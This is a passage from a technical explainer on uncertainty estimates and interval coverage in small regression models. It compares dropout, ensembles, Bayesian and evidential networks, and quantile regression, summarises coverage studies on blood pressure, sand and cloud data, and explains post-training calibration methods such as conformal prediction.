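With a dropout rate of 10% and 16 signals that each contribute 0.5 °C to a predicted temperature rise of 8 °C, the standard deviation is 0.67 °C. If 64 signals contribute 0.125 °C each, the prediction is the same but the standard deviation is only 0.33 °C. The estimated model uncertainty is therefore larger for the narrower network in this example, even if both networks learned from the same data.

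The formula doesn't include the number of training examples, so more data will reduce the spread only if they change the weights or the user lowers the dropout rate. A small network also has few redundant signals, so a dropout rate high enough to produce a useful spread may make the predictions worse.

### Variational Bayesian networks

A Bayesian neural network replaces each fixed weight with a probability distribution. The distribution before training is the *prior*. Training turns it into a *posterior*, which is narrower for weights that the data determine well. To make a prediction, the user draws many sets of weights from the posterior, runs the network with each, and adds the average of the predicted variances to the variance of the predicted means.

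The exact posterior is usually too complex to calculate. Variational methods replace it with a simpler distribution q, often an independent normal distribution for each weight, and choose q to minimise

KL(q ‖ prior) − E[log p(data | weights)],

where KL measures how far q is from the prior and E averages over weights drawn from q. The second term grows with the number of training examples but the first does not. With 40 examples, the choice of prior therefore has much more influence on sigma than with 40,000.

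Treating the weights as independent can make sigma too small or too large. Suppose two weights each have a posterior variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The best independent approximation gives each a variance of 0.19. A prediction that equals their sum then has a variance of 0.38, a tenth of the correct value of 3.8. If the prediction equals their difference instead, the approximation still gives 0.38, which is nearly twice the correct value of 0.2.

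Small networks can often use a more exact method, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which explores the posterior by simulating a particle moving through the space of possible weights. Haußmann and colleagues use it as a reference for methods that need less computation, and note that it becomes prohibitively slow on large problems because every move requires several passes over the full dataset. With a few hundred examples, those passes take little time.

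### Quantile regression

Quantile regression learns the ends of an interval directly, without a sigma. For a quantile level τ, the loss for a predicted value q is τ(y − q) if the outcome y lies above q and (1 − τ)(q − y) if it lies below. Raising q slightly lowers the loss by τ per unit for each outcome above q and raises it by 1 − τ per unit for each outcome below. The average loss is lowest when these changes cancel, which happens when a share τ of outcomes lies below q. A network that outputs the 2.275% and 97.725% quantiles therefore gives a counterpart to the two-sigma interval without assuming normal errors.

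The method estimates the spread of outcomes but adds nothing for uncertainty in its own estimates. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*, proved that this makes coverage too low even if the model has the correct linear form. For an upper quantile τ, with d inputs and n training cases, the share of new outcomes below the fitted line is approximately

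τ − (τ − ½)d/n

when d/n is small. With ten training cases per input, a line meant to lie above 90% of outcomes lies above only about 86%.

Errors in the slope explain why average coverage falls below its target. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1, so the correct 90% line is 1.28 above the mean. If the fitted line is 0.3 too high for half of the inputs and 0.3 too low for the rest, it lies above 94.3% of outcomes in the first half and 83.7% in the second, so average coverage is 89.0%. Outcomes are denser closer to the mean, so lowering the line loses more of them than raising it by the same amount gains.

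Bai and colleagues expect a similar shortfall for intervals with two fitted ends. If the shortfall is equal at both ends, an interval meant to contain 80% of outcomes would contain about 72% in their example. The uncorrected normal intervals from the linear regression would contain about 75% at the same ratio of parameters to data. Their coverage is slightly better because they are based on an assumed noise shape, which is correct in this case.

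Wide intervals are especially hard to learn this way from a small dataset. Of 100 training points, only two or three should lie above the 97.725% line needed for a two-sigma interval, and usually none above the 99.865% line needed for a three-sigma interval. When there are clearly more inputs than training cases, the linear model can pass through every point. Bai and colleagues show that with symmetric noise, the fitted line then lies above about half of new outcomes, whatever quantile it was meant to estimate. The upper and lower lines coincide, so the interval has zero width. Similarly, the variance output of a network that fits its training noise shrinks to zero.

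### Can noise and model uncertainty be separated?

Ensembles, dropout and variational networks split the variance into two parts, which users often treat as separate measurements of noise and model uncertainty. A clinic might use this split to decide whether to recruit more patients, going ahead if most of the variance is attributed to model uncertainty but seeing no point if most is attributed to noise.

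Bias makes this reading unreliable. In the earlier example, the predictions were 1.5 °C too low and the best variance was 6.25. If all members of an ensemble shared that bias, the estimated noise variance would be 6.25 and the model variance zero, even though 2.25 of the 6.25 comes from bias that a better model could remove. Jiménez and colleagues found this pattern in an ensemble trained on a synthetic curve. In one region, the curve had almost no noise but oscillated too quickly for the networks to learn. The ensemble's estimates there showed substantial noise and little model uncertainty.

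*Conditional Flow Models Convert Epistemic Uncertainty into Apparent Aleatoric Variance* (Sharma, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in a newer kind of model. A conditional flow model turns a random number into a possible outcome for a given input by moving it step by step in directions learned in training. Repeating this many times produces a predictive distribution. One test used 128 observations generated from a slow wave with a fast wave on top and very little noise. The model learned the slow wave but not the fast one, and its predictive distribution was much wider than the noise.

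Across several curves, training methods and amounts of smoothing, the excess variance correlated at 0.85 with the squared bias and was usually at least as large. The researchers also proved that, under an idealised form of smoothing in which the model mixes the outcomes of neighbouring inputs, the learned variance is on average at least the noise variance plus the squared bias. The proof doesn't cover neural networks in general. In the experiments, the excess variance shrank as the fit improved, which identifies it as model uncertainty, but it can't be distinguished from noise using the predictive distribution alone.

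Sharma and colleagues found that networks with the Gaussian loss, dropout, ensembles and variational networks also widened their predicted spread to account for what they had failed to learn. These methods centred the spread on the smoothed prediction, while the flow model put more of it near the peaks and troughs of the fast wave, where the outcomes were. Unlike the other methods, the flow model kept its coverage close to nominal until it began to overfit. A variance can therefore include all of the bias and still give poor coverage if the distribution has the wrong shape.

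Evidential regression has a more basic problem. Its appeal for a small model is that one network estimates both kinds of uncertainty in a single pass. The network outputs four numbers, γ, ν, α and β, which describe a distribution over possible means and variances. The prediction is γ, and the two parts of the variance are

noise = β/(α − 1) and model = β/(ν(α − 1)).

The predictive distribution is a Student's t that depends on ν and β only through β(1 + ν)/ν. When α = 3, setting ν = 1 and β = 4 gives a noise variance of 2 and a model variance of 2, while setting ν = 3 and β = 6 gives 3 and 1. Both settings give the same predictive distribution, so every interval has the same coverage under each, and outcome data cannot distinguish the two splits, however much there is.

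A penalty in the loss, proportional to the size of the error times 2ν + α, determines the choice between them. For a fixed predictive distribution, this penalty always falls as ν decreases. It therefore shifts variance from noise to model uncertainty, regardless of how much data there is. Jiménez and colleagues cite analyses that similarly find that such estimates depend heavily on the penalty and are meaningful only relative to one another. Haußmann and colleagues add that the reported model uncertainty may not vanish even with unlimited data.

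*Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) goes further and argues that noise plus model uncertainty does not always equal total uncertainty. Missing data and changing conditions, for example, add uncertainty that doesn't fit well into either category.

There is also evidence that the estimates contain useful information. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz et al., 2026) tested 17 methods on 13 datasets with real inputs and simulated outcomes, so the true uncertainties were known. The methods' noise estimates had average rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.86 with the true noise. For model uncertainty, the range was 0.16 to 0.69, with two methods based on Gaussian processes at the top and an evidential network near the bottom. Every method tracked the spread of functions consistent with the data better than it tracked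 a measure that also included the prediction's bias.

Critics often object that the two estimates rise and fall together. Bench and colleagues accept that some correlation is inevitable, because noisy cases tend to be less well represented in the training data, but say that it should be low. In the simulated datasets, the true noise and the true spread of plausible functions had an average rank correlation of 0.42. The estimates from ordinary ensembles had a similar correlation, 0.36, so it isn't a sign of failure. One method based on decision trees had a correlation of 1.00. Its two estimates ranked the cases identically, so splitting the uncertainty added no information about which cases needed more data.

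We can test more directly whether a small model has enough data and the right form by training it on more data, or by training a more flexible model, and seeing whether the errors on new cases shrink.

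## What have coverage tests of small models found?

On data similar to the training data, coverage tests have found intervals that range from near-perfect to missing half of the outcomes. The method used to estimate sigma and the amount of independent data seem to explain more of this variation than the number of parameters does. However, none of the main studies separates these factors cleanly, and the most detailed one uses networks that are not tiny.

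### Blood pressure from pulse signals

Bench and colleagues trained networks to estimate blood pressure from ten seconds of a light-based pulse signal, the kind a finger clip or smartwatch records. The data came from surgical patients, and a sensor inside an artery measured their true blood pressure.

One network is a residual network with 50 blocks (ResNet below). The other is a one-dimensional version of AlexNet, a more generic design with less capacity. Both were trained on more than 400,000 recordings, but these came from fewer than 1,300 patients, so they contain much less independent information than the same number of recordings from different patients would.

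The table shows coverage for systolic pressure, the higher of the two blood pressure numbers, as percentages converted back from the study's coverage ratios. Each cell gives coverage at one sigma and then two, with targets of 68.3% and 95.4%. "Seen" patients also had recordings in the training set, and "new" patients did not.

| Method | AlexNet, seen patients | ResNet, seen patients | AlexNet, new patients | ResNet, new patients |
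|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 65.5%, 93.4% | 65.5%, 92.8% | 68.1%, 96.4% | 64.9%, 94.1% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 66.4%, 93.8% | 74.1%, 96.2% | 67.0%, 95.2% | 67.4%, 95.5% |
| Ensemble of five | 70.0%, 95.6% | 75.6%, 96.9% | 67.6%, 95.8% | 68.3%, 95.9% |
| Quantile regression | 65.1%, 93.5% | 65.2%, 93.6% | 66.2%, 94.6% | 64.9%, 94.8% |
| Average error, mmHg | 10.3 to 10.6 | 8.4 to 9.5 | 12.4 to 12.5 | 12.3 to 12.9 |

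On patients seen in training, the single networks were slightly overconfident. The ResNet's two-sigma intervals missed 7.2% of the true values instead of the expected 4.6%. The difference is unlikely to be chance, because the standard error would be only 0.6 percentage points even if each patient's recordings were all hits or all misses.

Combining five ResNets into an ensemble raised one-sigma coverage from 65.5% to 75.6%, turning mild overconfidence into underconfidence. Averaging the networks reduced the mean absolute error from 9.28 to 8.64 mmHg, which by itself would have raised coverage to roughly 69%. The rest of the increase came from adding the networks' disagreement to the variance.

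Errors were larger for new patients, but coverage was no worse, because the predicted sigmas were larger too. This is probably because each network's training ended when its loss on a separate validation set stopped improving, and in the new-patient version that set came from 90 people outside the training data. Training could then end before the sigmas became much too small for new patients.

The good coverage on new patients is also uncertain, because the test recordings came from only 144 people. The standard error could be as large as 3.9 percentage points at one sigma and 1.7 at two. Every figure in the last two coverage columns is within that distance of its target, so the data don't show which methods have better coverage on new patients.

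Checks on parts of the data found faults that overall coverage did not show. For new patients, the ResNet ensemble's coverage was within half a percentage point of both targets. But when the recordings were sorted by sigma into 15 groups, its ENCE, the average gap between sigma and typical error, was 4.1%, compared with 10.9% for the single ResNet. Plots of these groups showed overconfidence at some sizes of sigma and underconfidence at others, and the pattern varied more for new patients than for seen ones. With quantile regression on seen patients, the sigmas derived from the two-sigma intervals were too small where errors were largest.

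Bench and colleagues also plotted each recording's error against its sigma and concluded from the wide scatter that no method was reliable for individual predictions. The scatter is weaker evidence than the grouped results, because individual errors vary widely even when the sigmas are correct.

### Sand under pressure

A study of sand comes closer to testing models that are small in both senses. *A Recursive Bayesian Neural Network for Constitutive Modeling of Sands* (Noor, Ramana and colleagues, 2025) uses networks with roughly 5,000 to 140,000 parameters, trained on between 22 and 72 tests. In each test, a press deforms a cylinder of sand, either in the laboratory or in a simulation. At each step of the test, the network predicts the stress in the sand and one other quantity, such as its volume or water pressure. These predictions become inputs for the next step, so early errors can grow.

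The table gives the coverage of 95% intervals for networks that output a mean and a variance, and for variational Bayesian networks. Results for single networks are the median and range over five configurations, and "pooled" means the combined prediction of the best ones.

| Dataset | Variance output, single | Variance output, pooled | Bayesian, single | Bayesian, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, steady loading | 51% (1–98%) | 96% | 90% (68–100%) | 99% |
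| Simulated, repeated loading | 67% (55–77%) | 95% | 97% (95–99%) | 99% |
| Baskarp sand, steady loading | 53% (26–65%) | 87% | 90% (82–96%) | 97% |
| Ottawa sand, repeated loading | 94% (74–97%) | 100% | 97% (95–100%) | 99% |

If errors are normal and centred, 51% coverage from a 95% interval means sigma is about a third of its correct size. The simulated tests contain no measurement noise, so nearly all of the error comes from the model. A variance learned from training errors can miss much of that error. Pooling networks adds their disagreement to the variance, which restored most of the missing width on three of the datasets.

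On the simulated tests with steady loading, a single variance-output network could have 98% coverage or 1%, depending on which of the five configurations was used. The configurations differ in settings such as width, depth and learning rate, and Noor and colleagues trained each with only one seed, so the results don't show how much coverage would vary between seeds alone.

The individual Bayesian networks did better because their intervals include uncertainty about the weights. Their prior also affected coverage. When the researchers reduced its influence by a factor of 10,000, pooled coverage of the worst-covered quantity fell from 95% to 92% on Baskarp sand and from 98% to 93% on Ottawa sand.

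Average coverage across a dataset can also hide poor coverage on a single specimen. The pooled variance-output networks covered 87% of the Baskarp measurements overall but only 22% for one quantity on their worst specimen. The pooled Bayesian networks covered 97% overall and 65% in their worst case. Across all four datasets, the pooled Bayesian networks' intervals contained at least 90% of the measurements of every quantity for 19 of the 21 test specimens, compared with 13 for the pooled variance-output networks.

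Monte Carlo dropout reached that standard for 20 specimens. On Ottawa sand its coverage was 100%, but the intervals were useless because they were as wide as the whole range of the data. Its predictions there were barely better than predicting the average measurement every time.

Some of the overconfidence in these results may come from extrapolation. All six Baskarp test specimens were at pressures just outside the training range, and several in the other datasets were at or beyond the edge of the training conditions.

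### Why a larger sample may not be enough

Low coverage in single networks can also come from how the interval is built, not only from unusual sand. Wu and Politis (2025), in *Calibration Prediction Interval for Non-parametric Regression and Neural Networks*, examined a common way to build an interval from estimates of the average outcome, μ̂, and the average squared outcome, κ̂, at a given input. The estimated variance is κ̂ − μ̂², and the interval extends 1.96 times its square root on each side of μ̂. In their simulations, these intervals contained too few outcomes even when the data were normal and the sample was large.

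A short calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that both estimates are right on average, the noise variance is v, and μ̂ varies between training sets with variance e. The average of μ̂² is μ² + e, so the estimated variance averages v − e. But the error on a new case includes the noise and the error in μ̂, so its variance is v + e. Uncertainty in the fit therefore lowers the estimated variance and raises the variance of the error. With e = 0.2v, the estimated variance averages 0.8v and the error variance is 1.2v, the same as in the linear regression with 20 parameters and 100 points.

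More data reduce e, but a flexible network may need a very large sample to make e negligible. Wu and Politis instead train a separate network for each of many thresholds to estimate the probability that the outcome falls below it. They then choose two thresholds so that the outcome has an estimated probability of at least 95% of falling between them. The resulting interval is usually somewhat wider than one based on the estimated percentiles alone.

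### Cloud properties with 25 million training points

Overconfidence can disappear when data are abundant. In *Using Distributional Regression Networks to Retrieve Cloud Properties from Solar Satellite Channels*, Franzoni, Bülte and colleagues (2026) trained a network on about 25 million simulated satellite pixels to estimate five cloud properties and their uncertainties from reflected sunlight.

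On 3.1 million test pixels, one-sigma coverage was 69.4% for the logarithm of optical thickness (a measure of how strongly a cloud blocks light), 76.1% for the share of the cloud made of ice, and about 72% for the other three properties. All five figures are above the 68.3% expected from a normal distribution, so the network was slightly underconfident. The researchers attribute departures from the normal curve mainly to properties with fixed limits. The ice share, for example, must lie between 0 and 1 and is often exactly 0 or 1.

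This test set is very similar to the training data. All the pixels came from 30 days of simulated summer weather and were split randomly between training and test sets, so neighbouring pixels of the same cloud could end up one in each set.

Franzoni and colleagues also divided the pixels into 18 situations, such as thin ice clouds that fill the whole pixel. For cloud fraction, the share of the pixel covered by cloud, one-sigma coverage ranged from 10% to 97%. The 10% came from a situation with only about 170 test pixels, but coverage was also just 44% for thick, broken clouds containing both water and ice, which made up 5% of the test set.

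Even a perfect model can fail this test, because the situations depend on the true cloud properties, which include the quantities being predicted. The good weather model from earlier, for example, has a correct sigma of 2 °C in a climate with a mean of 10 °C and a standard deviation of 7 °C. Its one-sigma intervals contain the truth on 70% of the days that reach exactly 10 °C but only 53% of those that reach 31 °C. Coverage falls because days selected for being hot also tend to be hotter than predicted.

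Bench and colleagues' test of a second task, detecting an irregular heartbeat, has the same problem. For an ensemble of AlexNets, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 7.6 percentage points overall. Splitting the recordings by true diagnosis gave 2.6 points for those without the condition and 23.7 for those with it. But this split can make confidence look wrong when it is exactly right. If a model gives a 70% chance of the condition to a group of recordings and 70% of them have it, its diagnosis is right for every recording with the condition and wrong for every one without it. Its 70% confidence therefore looks too low for the first set and too high for the second.

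Grouping by predictions avoids this bias because predictions are available before the outcome. When Franzoni and colleagues grouped pixels by predicted optical thickness and cloud fraction, coverage was mostly a little too high in groups with more than 150 test pixels. In smaller groups it was further off, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Chance explains part of this, but the researchers suggest that the network, despite 25 million training points, also had too few examples of rare clouds to learn their uncertainty.

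### Does size itself matter?

None of these studies varies the number of parameters and the amount of data separately while holding everything else fixed. Bench and colleagues' two networks also differ in architecture and dropout rate, and their learning rates differ by a factor of ten. Noor and colleagues' datasets differ in the kind of sand, loading, noise and how far the test specimens lie from the training conditions.

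Two experiments from earlier sections come closer. Bahl and colleagues enlarged a network for particle collisions and found that its predictions became less biased, though this is weak evidence about coverage. Rasmussen and colleagues compared random forests trained on 100 and on 150,000 molecules, and those trained on more data had better sigmas. But trees usually grow larger when trained on more data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data either.

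The two effects are easy to separate in a linear regression of the correct form. The table extends the earlier example of 20 parameters and 100 points to other sizes and shows uncorrected two-sigma coverage.

| Parameters | 100 training points | 400 training points | 1,600 training points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94.3% | 95.2% | 95.4% |
| 20 | 89.8% | 94.3% | 95.2% |
| 80 | 49.5% | 89.8% | 94.3% |

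Coverage stays the same when the number of parameters and the amount of data both quadruple. When only the data quadruple, the variance from uncertain parameters falls to a quarter but the noise variance stays the same, so sigma approaches the noise level instead of zero. In this setting, coverage is better with fewer parameters and worse with fewer training points.

The pattern in the table may not hold for other models. A model with too few parameters can still have nearly nominal coverage overall, because its learned sigma includes its prediction bias. Penalties and early stopping can also keep a large neural network from using its full capacity.

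On seen patients, coverage at two sigma differed by only 0.6 points between the single ResNet and the single AlexNet. The networks with 8 to 32 hidden neurons described in the first section were underconfident. Parameter count alone therefore seems a poor guide to whether a model's intervals will be too narrow.

A direct experiment would train one architecture at every combination of several widths and training-set sizes, repeat each with several seeds, and score every version on the same test cases. If each version is tuned separately, some of the difference between sizes may come from tuning, but shared training settings may suit one size better than another.

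### What a good result would look like

The blood pressure, sand and cloud studies do not report coverage at three sigma, where heavy tails would be most visible. A more complete test of a small model might use 2,000 independent cases, divided by their inputs into four groups of 500. If the model's sigmas were right and its errors were normally distributed, about 95% of such tests would give results in the ranges below.

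| Sigma level | Nominal coverage | All 2,000 cases | One group of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.27% | 66.2% to 70.3% | 64.2% to 72.3% |
| 2 | 95.45% | 94.5% to 96.4% | 93.6% to 97.3% |
| 3 | 99.73% | 1 to 10 misses | 0 to 4 misses |

Testing four groups at three levels gives 12 results, so it would not be surprising if one fell slightly outside its range. Coverage of 88% at two sigma in one group would be a real fault, even if overall coverage was 95%.

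The model trained from each seed should also pass on its own, because users will often deploy a single trained model. All the models are tested on the same cases, so large differences in coverage between them come from training. Two-sigma coverage between 94.5% and 96% across five seeds would be reassuring, but a spread from 85% to 99% would not be, whatever the average.

The intervals also need to be informative. If some cases are harder to predict than others, the model's own sigmas should give a clearly better log score than a constant sigma.

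## Can the intervals be corrected after training?

A model's coverage can often be corrected without retraining. The correction compares the model's predicted uncertainties with its actual errors on a calibration set, then adjusts the intervals for new cases. The simplest method fits a single number, while more flexible methods also correct the shape of the error distribution.

### Multiplying every sigma by one number

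If a model's sigmas are all too small by the same proportion, one factor can correct them:

1. For each of the n calibration cases, compute the standardised error z.
2. Take the root mean square, s = √((1/n) Σ zᵢ²).
3. For every new case, replace σ with sσ.

Levi and colleagues derive a correction of this kind from the log score. Multiplying every sigma by s makes the average score on the calibration set ln s + (average z²)/(2s²), plus terms that don't depend on s. Setting its derivative to zero gives s² equal to the average z².

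In the earlier linear regression with 20 parameters and 100 training points, sigma was 0.816 times its correct size, so the standardised errors had a standard deviation of 1.22. Multiplying every sigma by 1.22 restores nominal coverage at all three levels. A factor below 1 corrects underconfidence. *Towards Reliable Uncertainty Quantification via Deep Ensembles in Multi-output Regression Task* (2023) used factors fitted on 980 cases to narrow the intervals of underconfident ensembles that predicted six aerodynamic coefficients.

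Levi and colleagues tested the method on a network that draws boxes around objects in photographs of roads. They used about 6,000 images to fit one factor for each of the four numbers that define a box. The factors were between 1.1 and 1.2, so the network had been mildly overconfident. The ENCE, the average relative gap between sigma and typical error, was 12.6% to 25.4% before the correction and 4.7% to 8.4% after it.

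A single factor can't correct the shape of the distribution. Suppose sigma is half its correct size and the errors also have the heavy tails of the earlier Student's t example. Coverage is then 55.0%, 81.8% and 91.9% at one, two and three sigma. The root mean square of z is 2, and doubling every sigma raises coverage to 81.8%, 95.9% and 98.6%. Two-sigma coverage is then nearly right, but one-sigma coverage is far too high and three-sigma intervals still miss five times too often. Correcting both would require narrowing the one-sigma intervals and widening the three-sigma intervals, but a single factor widens or narrows all of them together.

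The correction factor is also uncertain. With normal errors, its relative standard error is about 1/√(2n) for n calibration cases. For 100 cases that is 7%, enough to change two-sigma coverage by about 1.5 percentage points. Heavy-tailed errors make the factor even less stable. One 20-sigma error among 400 otherwise well-calibrated cases would widen every interval by about 41%.

### Remapping the percentages

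Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, proposed a more flexible correction that relabels the model's percentages. If only 80 of 100 outcomes fall below the model's 95% quantiles, the method treats those quantiles as 80% quantiles from then on. The full procedure uses the probability integral transform from the earlier section on diagnostics:

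1. For each calibration case, compute u = F(y), the probability that the model gave to values up to the true one.
2. For each level p, let R(p) be the share of calibration cases with u ≤ p.
3. For a new case, replace the model's cumulative distribution F(y) with R(F(y)).

To build a corrected two-sigma interval, the user finds the levels at which R equals 2.275% and 97.725%, then takes the model's original quantiles at those levels. Kuleshov and colleagues recommend fitting R with isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never decreases.

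Remapping can correct heavy tails. With plenty of calibration data, the remapped intervals in the example above would extend to 1.38, 3.82 and 10.6 times the model's original sigma, and coverage would be right at all three levels. Remapping can also correct predictions that are consistently too high or too low, because the two ends of an interval can move by different amounts.

Kuleshov and colleagues tested this correction on eight public datasets with between 194 and 8,192 examples. They measured calibration error as the sum of the squared gaps between nominal and observed frequencies at a set of levels. For Bayesian neural networks, the error fell on all eight datasets, from an average of 0.125 to 0.030. For Bayesian linear regression, the average fell from 0.077 to 0.036, but the error rose slightly on two datasets.

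Flexible corrections work less well when calibration data are scarce. In *Quantile Regularization* (2020), remapping with isotonic regression increased the calibration error in five of ten cases for networks with dropout and in seven of ten for deep ensembles, especially on the smaller datasets. It worked well on a very large dataset. Jordahn and colleagues applied isotonic regression to the predicted variances instead of the percentages. They found that it generally did no better than a single scale factor and overfitted on some datasets.

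Three-sigma intervals are the hardest to correct this way. With 100 calibration cases, R rises in steps of at least one percentage point, but only 0.135% of outcomes should fall beyond each end of a three-sigma interval, so the data contain almost no information about where those ends should be.

### Split conformal prediction

*Split conformal prediction* corrects an interval for one chosen coverage level and guarantees that coverage on average, even with a small calibration set. It works with any model and any error distribution. For a target coverage of 1 − α, the steps are:

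1. Train the model on one part of the data and keep n cases as a calibration set.
2. Compute a score for each calibration case, such as the size of its standardised error, |y − μ|/σ.
3. Let k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up, and let q be the k-th smallest score.
4. For a new case, use the interval from μ − qσ to μ + qσ.

Suppose there are only three calibration cases, with scores of 0.4, 0.9 and 1.6. For one-sigma coverage of 68.27%, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 2.73, which rounds up to k = 3, so q is the third-smallest score, 1.6. A forecast of 14 °C with a sigma of 2 °C then gets an interval from 10.8 to 17.2 °C.

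The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be *exchangeable*, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from the same distribution meet this condition. Because the model was trained on other data, the scores of these cases are exchangeable too. The new score is therefore equally likely to be the smallest of the four, the second smallest, the third or the largest. The interval misses the new case only if its score is the largest, so coverage is 75%.

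In general, the rank of the new score among all n + 1 scores is equally likely to be any number from 1 to n + 1. The true value is inside the interval exactly when that rank is k or lower, so if there are no ties,

P(y is inside the interval) = k/(n + 1).

Rounding up makes the coverage probability at least 1 − α, and it exceeds 1 − α by less than 1/(n + 1). This result doesn't require normal errors, correct sigmas or even a good model.

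*A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression* (Dheur and Ben Taieb, 2023) proved that quantile remapping is a special case of conformal prediction if R divides the count of cases by n + 1 instead of n. It also compared methods on 57 datasets with between 135 and 50,000 examples. Corrections after training gave significantly better calibration than penalties added during training, but the penalties often gave a better trade-off between calibration and sharpness. Combining both did not significantly improve calibration.

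### The cost of a small calibration set

If k is larger than n, there is no kth score to use, and only an infinitely long interval keeps the guarantee. Solving (n + 1)(1 − α) ≤ n gives n ≥ (1 − α)/α, so a finite interval needs at least 3 calibration cases at one sigma, 21 at two sigma and 370 at three sigma. In a study of 40 patients with one measurement each, setting aside 21 patients for calibration would be enough to guarantee two-sigma coverage with a finite interval, but even all 40 would be too few for three sigma.

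Meeting the minimum is not enough to make the intervals dependable, because the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that a user might have drawn. A user has only one, and its intervals may have a true coverage well above or below the target. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, explain how to calculate the spread. The true coverage of an interval is the probability that a new score falls below q. For continuous scores, that probability behaves like the k-th smallest of n random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and so

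coverage ~ Beta(k, n − k + 1).

With 100 calibration cases at two sigma, k is 97 and true coverage follows a Beta(97, 4) distribution, with a mean of 96.0% and a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points. About a third of such calibration sets produce intervals with true coverage below the nominal 95.45%.

| Calibration cases | Score used for two-sigma intervals | Average coverage | Standard deviation | One calibration set in 20 gives coverage below |
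|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | largest | 95.5% | 4.3 points | 86.7% |
| 100 | 97th smallest | 96.0% | 1.9 points | 92.4% |
| 400 | 383rd smallest | 95.5% | 1.0 points | 93.7% |
| 1,000 | 956th smallest | 95.5% | 0.7 points | 94.4% |

For normal errors, the single scale factor is slightly more precise because it uses the size of every error, while the conformal method depends on where one score falls. With 100 cases, the scale factor's coverage has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. But if the assumed shape of the errors is wrong, the resulting error in coverage can easily be larger than this gain in precision.

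Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues propose replacing the guarantee about average coverage with one about the particular intervals in use. The user chooses a minimum coverage and a confidence level, such as 90% coverage with 95% confidence. The method uses the smallest k for which the beta distribution gives at least a 95% probability of coverage above 90%. In one example, with 100 calibration cases and a 90% target, nearly half of ordinary conformal intervals had a true coverage below 90%, and about a tenth were below 86%. Under the new rule, at most 5% may fall below 90%.

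The stronger guarantee requires wider intervals. In that example, the new rule uses the 96th smallest score instead of the 91st, which raises average coverage from 90.1% to 95.0% and makes the intervals about 19% wider if the errors are normal. The guarantee also requires a larger calibration set. For 95% confidence that coverage is at least nominal, the minimum is 8 cases at one sigma, 65 at two and 1,109 at three. The researchers suggest accepting a lower minimum coverage or a lower confidence level if the intervals become too wide to be useful. They consider the method especially valuable for correcting different regions of the input space separately, because even a large dataset may leave few calibration cases per region.

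Both guarantees assume that the cases are exchangeable, and the beta distribution also assumes that they are independent. If 400 calibration measurements come from 40 patients, coverage for new patients can vary much more than the table shows, for the same reason that repeated measurements make a coverage test less precise.

The calibration set also takes data away from training. Kuleshov and colleagues suggest dividing the data into several parts and, for each part, training a model on all the others. Each part is then used to calibrate the model trained without it, and the final prediction averages the corrected models. This uses every example for both training and calibration, but the averaged prediction no longer has the exact guarantee of a single split.

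### Correcting noise and model uncertainty separately

A single factor widens all intervals in the same proportion. If a model's noise estimate is right but its estimate of model uncertainty is too small, this can make intervals too wide for familiar inputs, where noise dominates, and leave them too narrow for unusual ones.

Azizi, Bodik and colleagues (2025), in *CLEAR*, give each kind of uncertainty its own factor:

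half-width = γ₁ × noise + γ₂ × model.

CLEAR tries more than 4,000 values of the ratio γ₂/γ₁. For each ratio, it finds the smallest γ₁ whose intervals cover as many held-out cases as the conformal rule requires. It then chooses the ratio with the lowest quantile loss, a score that penalises both misses and unnecessary width. The main experiments used the same held-out data for both steps, so the exact conformal guarantee doesn't apply to them. Another experiment used separate data for each step.

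The CLEAR paper tested 95% intervals on 17 datasets, with ten random splits of each. It estimated model uncertainty from the spread of 100 models trained on resampled data, and noise from quantile regression on the errors of their median prediction. The table shows how much worse the alternatives were than CLEAR after all the intervals were adjusted to the same coverage on test data.

| Intervals based on | Extra width | Extra quantile loss |
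|---|---|---|
| Model uncertainty only | 17.5% | 15.8% |
| Noise only, quantiles fitted to the outcomes | 28.3% | 34.4% |
| Noise only, quantiles fitted to the errors | 3.0% | 9.4% |

The last row is the fairest comparison for the second factor because its intervals use the same noise estimate as CLEAR. Most of the 28.3% extra width in the second row therefore seems to come from a poorer noise estimate. The 9.4% difference in quantile loss suggests that adding model uncertainty still helped put the width where it was needed.

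The chosen factors changed sensibly with the data. When models predicted house prices from only two features, the corrected model uncertainty was 3% as large as the noise. With all the features, it was 7.7 times as large, and with the same features but only a fifth of the training data, it was 250 times as large. House prices are unlikely to have almost no noise, so the last ratio probably reflects which estimate was more useful for building intervals rather than the true balance between the two kinds of uncertainty.

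Two factors are also easier to overfit than one. All the calibration sets in the study had at least 150 cases, and Azizi and colleagues warn that smaller ones could be a problem.

### What correction changed in a molecular study

*Uncertainty Calibration in Molecular Machine Learning* (Garain, Pinheiro and colleagues, 2026) examines whether correction makes uncertainties more useful. It compares an evidential network, which estimates both kinds of uncertainty in one pass, with an ensemble of eight networks. Both predict the spatial extent of a molecule's electrons, using a dataset of about 130,000 small molecules.

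The evidential network and the ensemble were both underconfident before correction, with calibration errors of 0.25 and 0.27. Isotonic regression reduced these to 0.00 and 0.01. A single scale factor also brought the errors close to zero, as did a more complex method that varies the factor with the input.

The researchers then selected the predictions whose two-sigma intervals extended less than one unit (a squared Bohr radius) on each side. Before correction, the evidential network had no such predictions among 13,083 test molecules. After correction it had 3,307, and only 86 of them (2.6%) had errors of one unit or more. Across the whole test set, 12.4% of errors were that large, so the network's sigmas helped to identify its more accurate predictions.

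The corrected ensemble selected only 37 molecules. This result depends on a threshold the researchers chose by judgement, so it doesn't show that the ensemble's uncertainties were worse in general. Before correction, the ensemble's sigmas were much smaller on average than the evidential network's.

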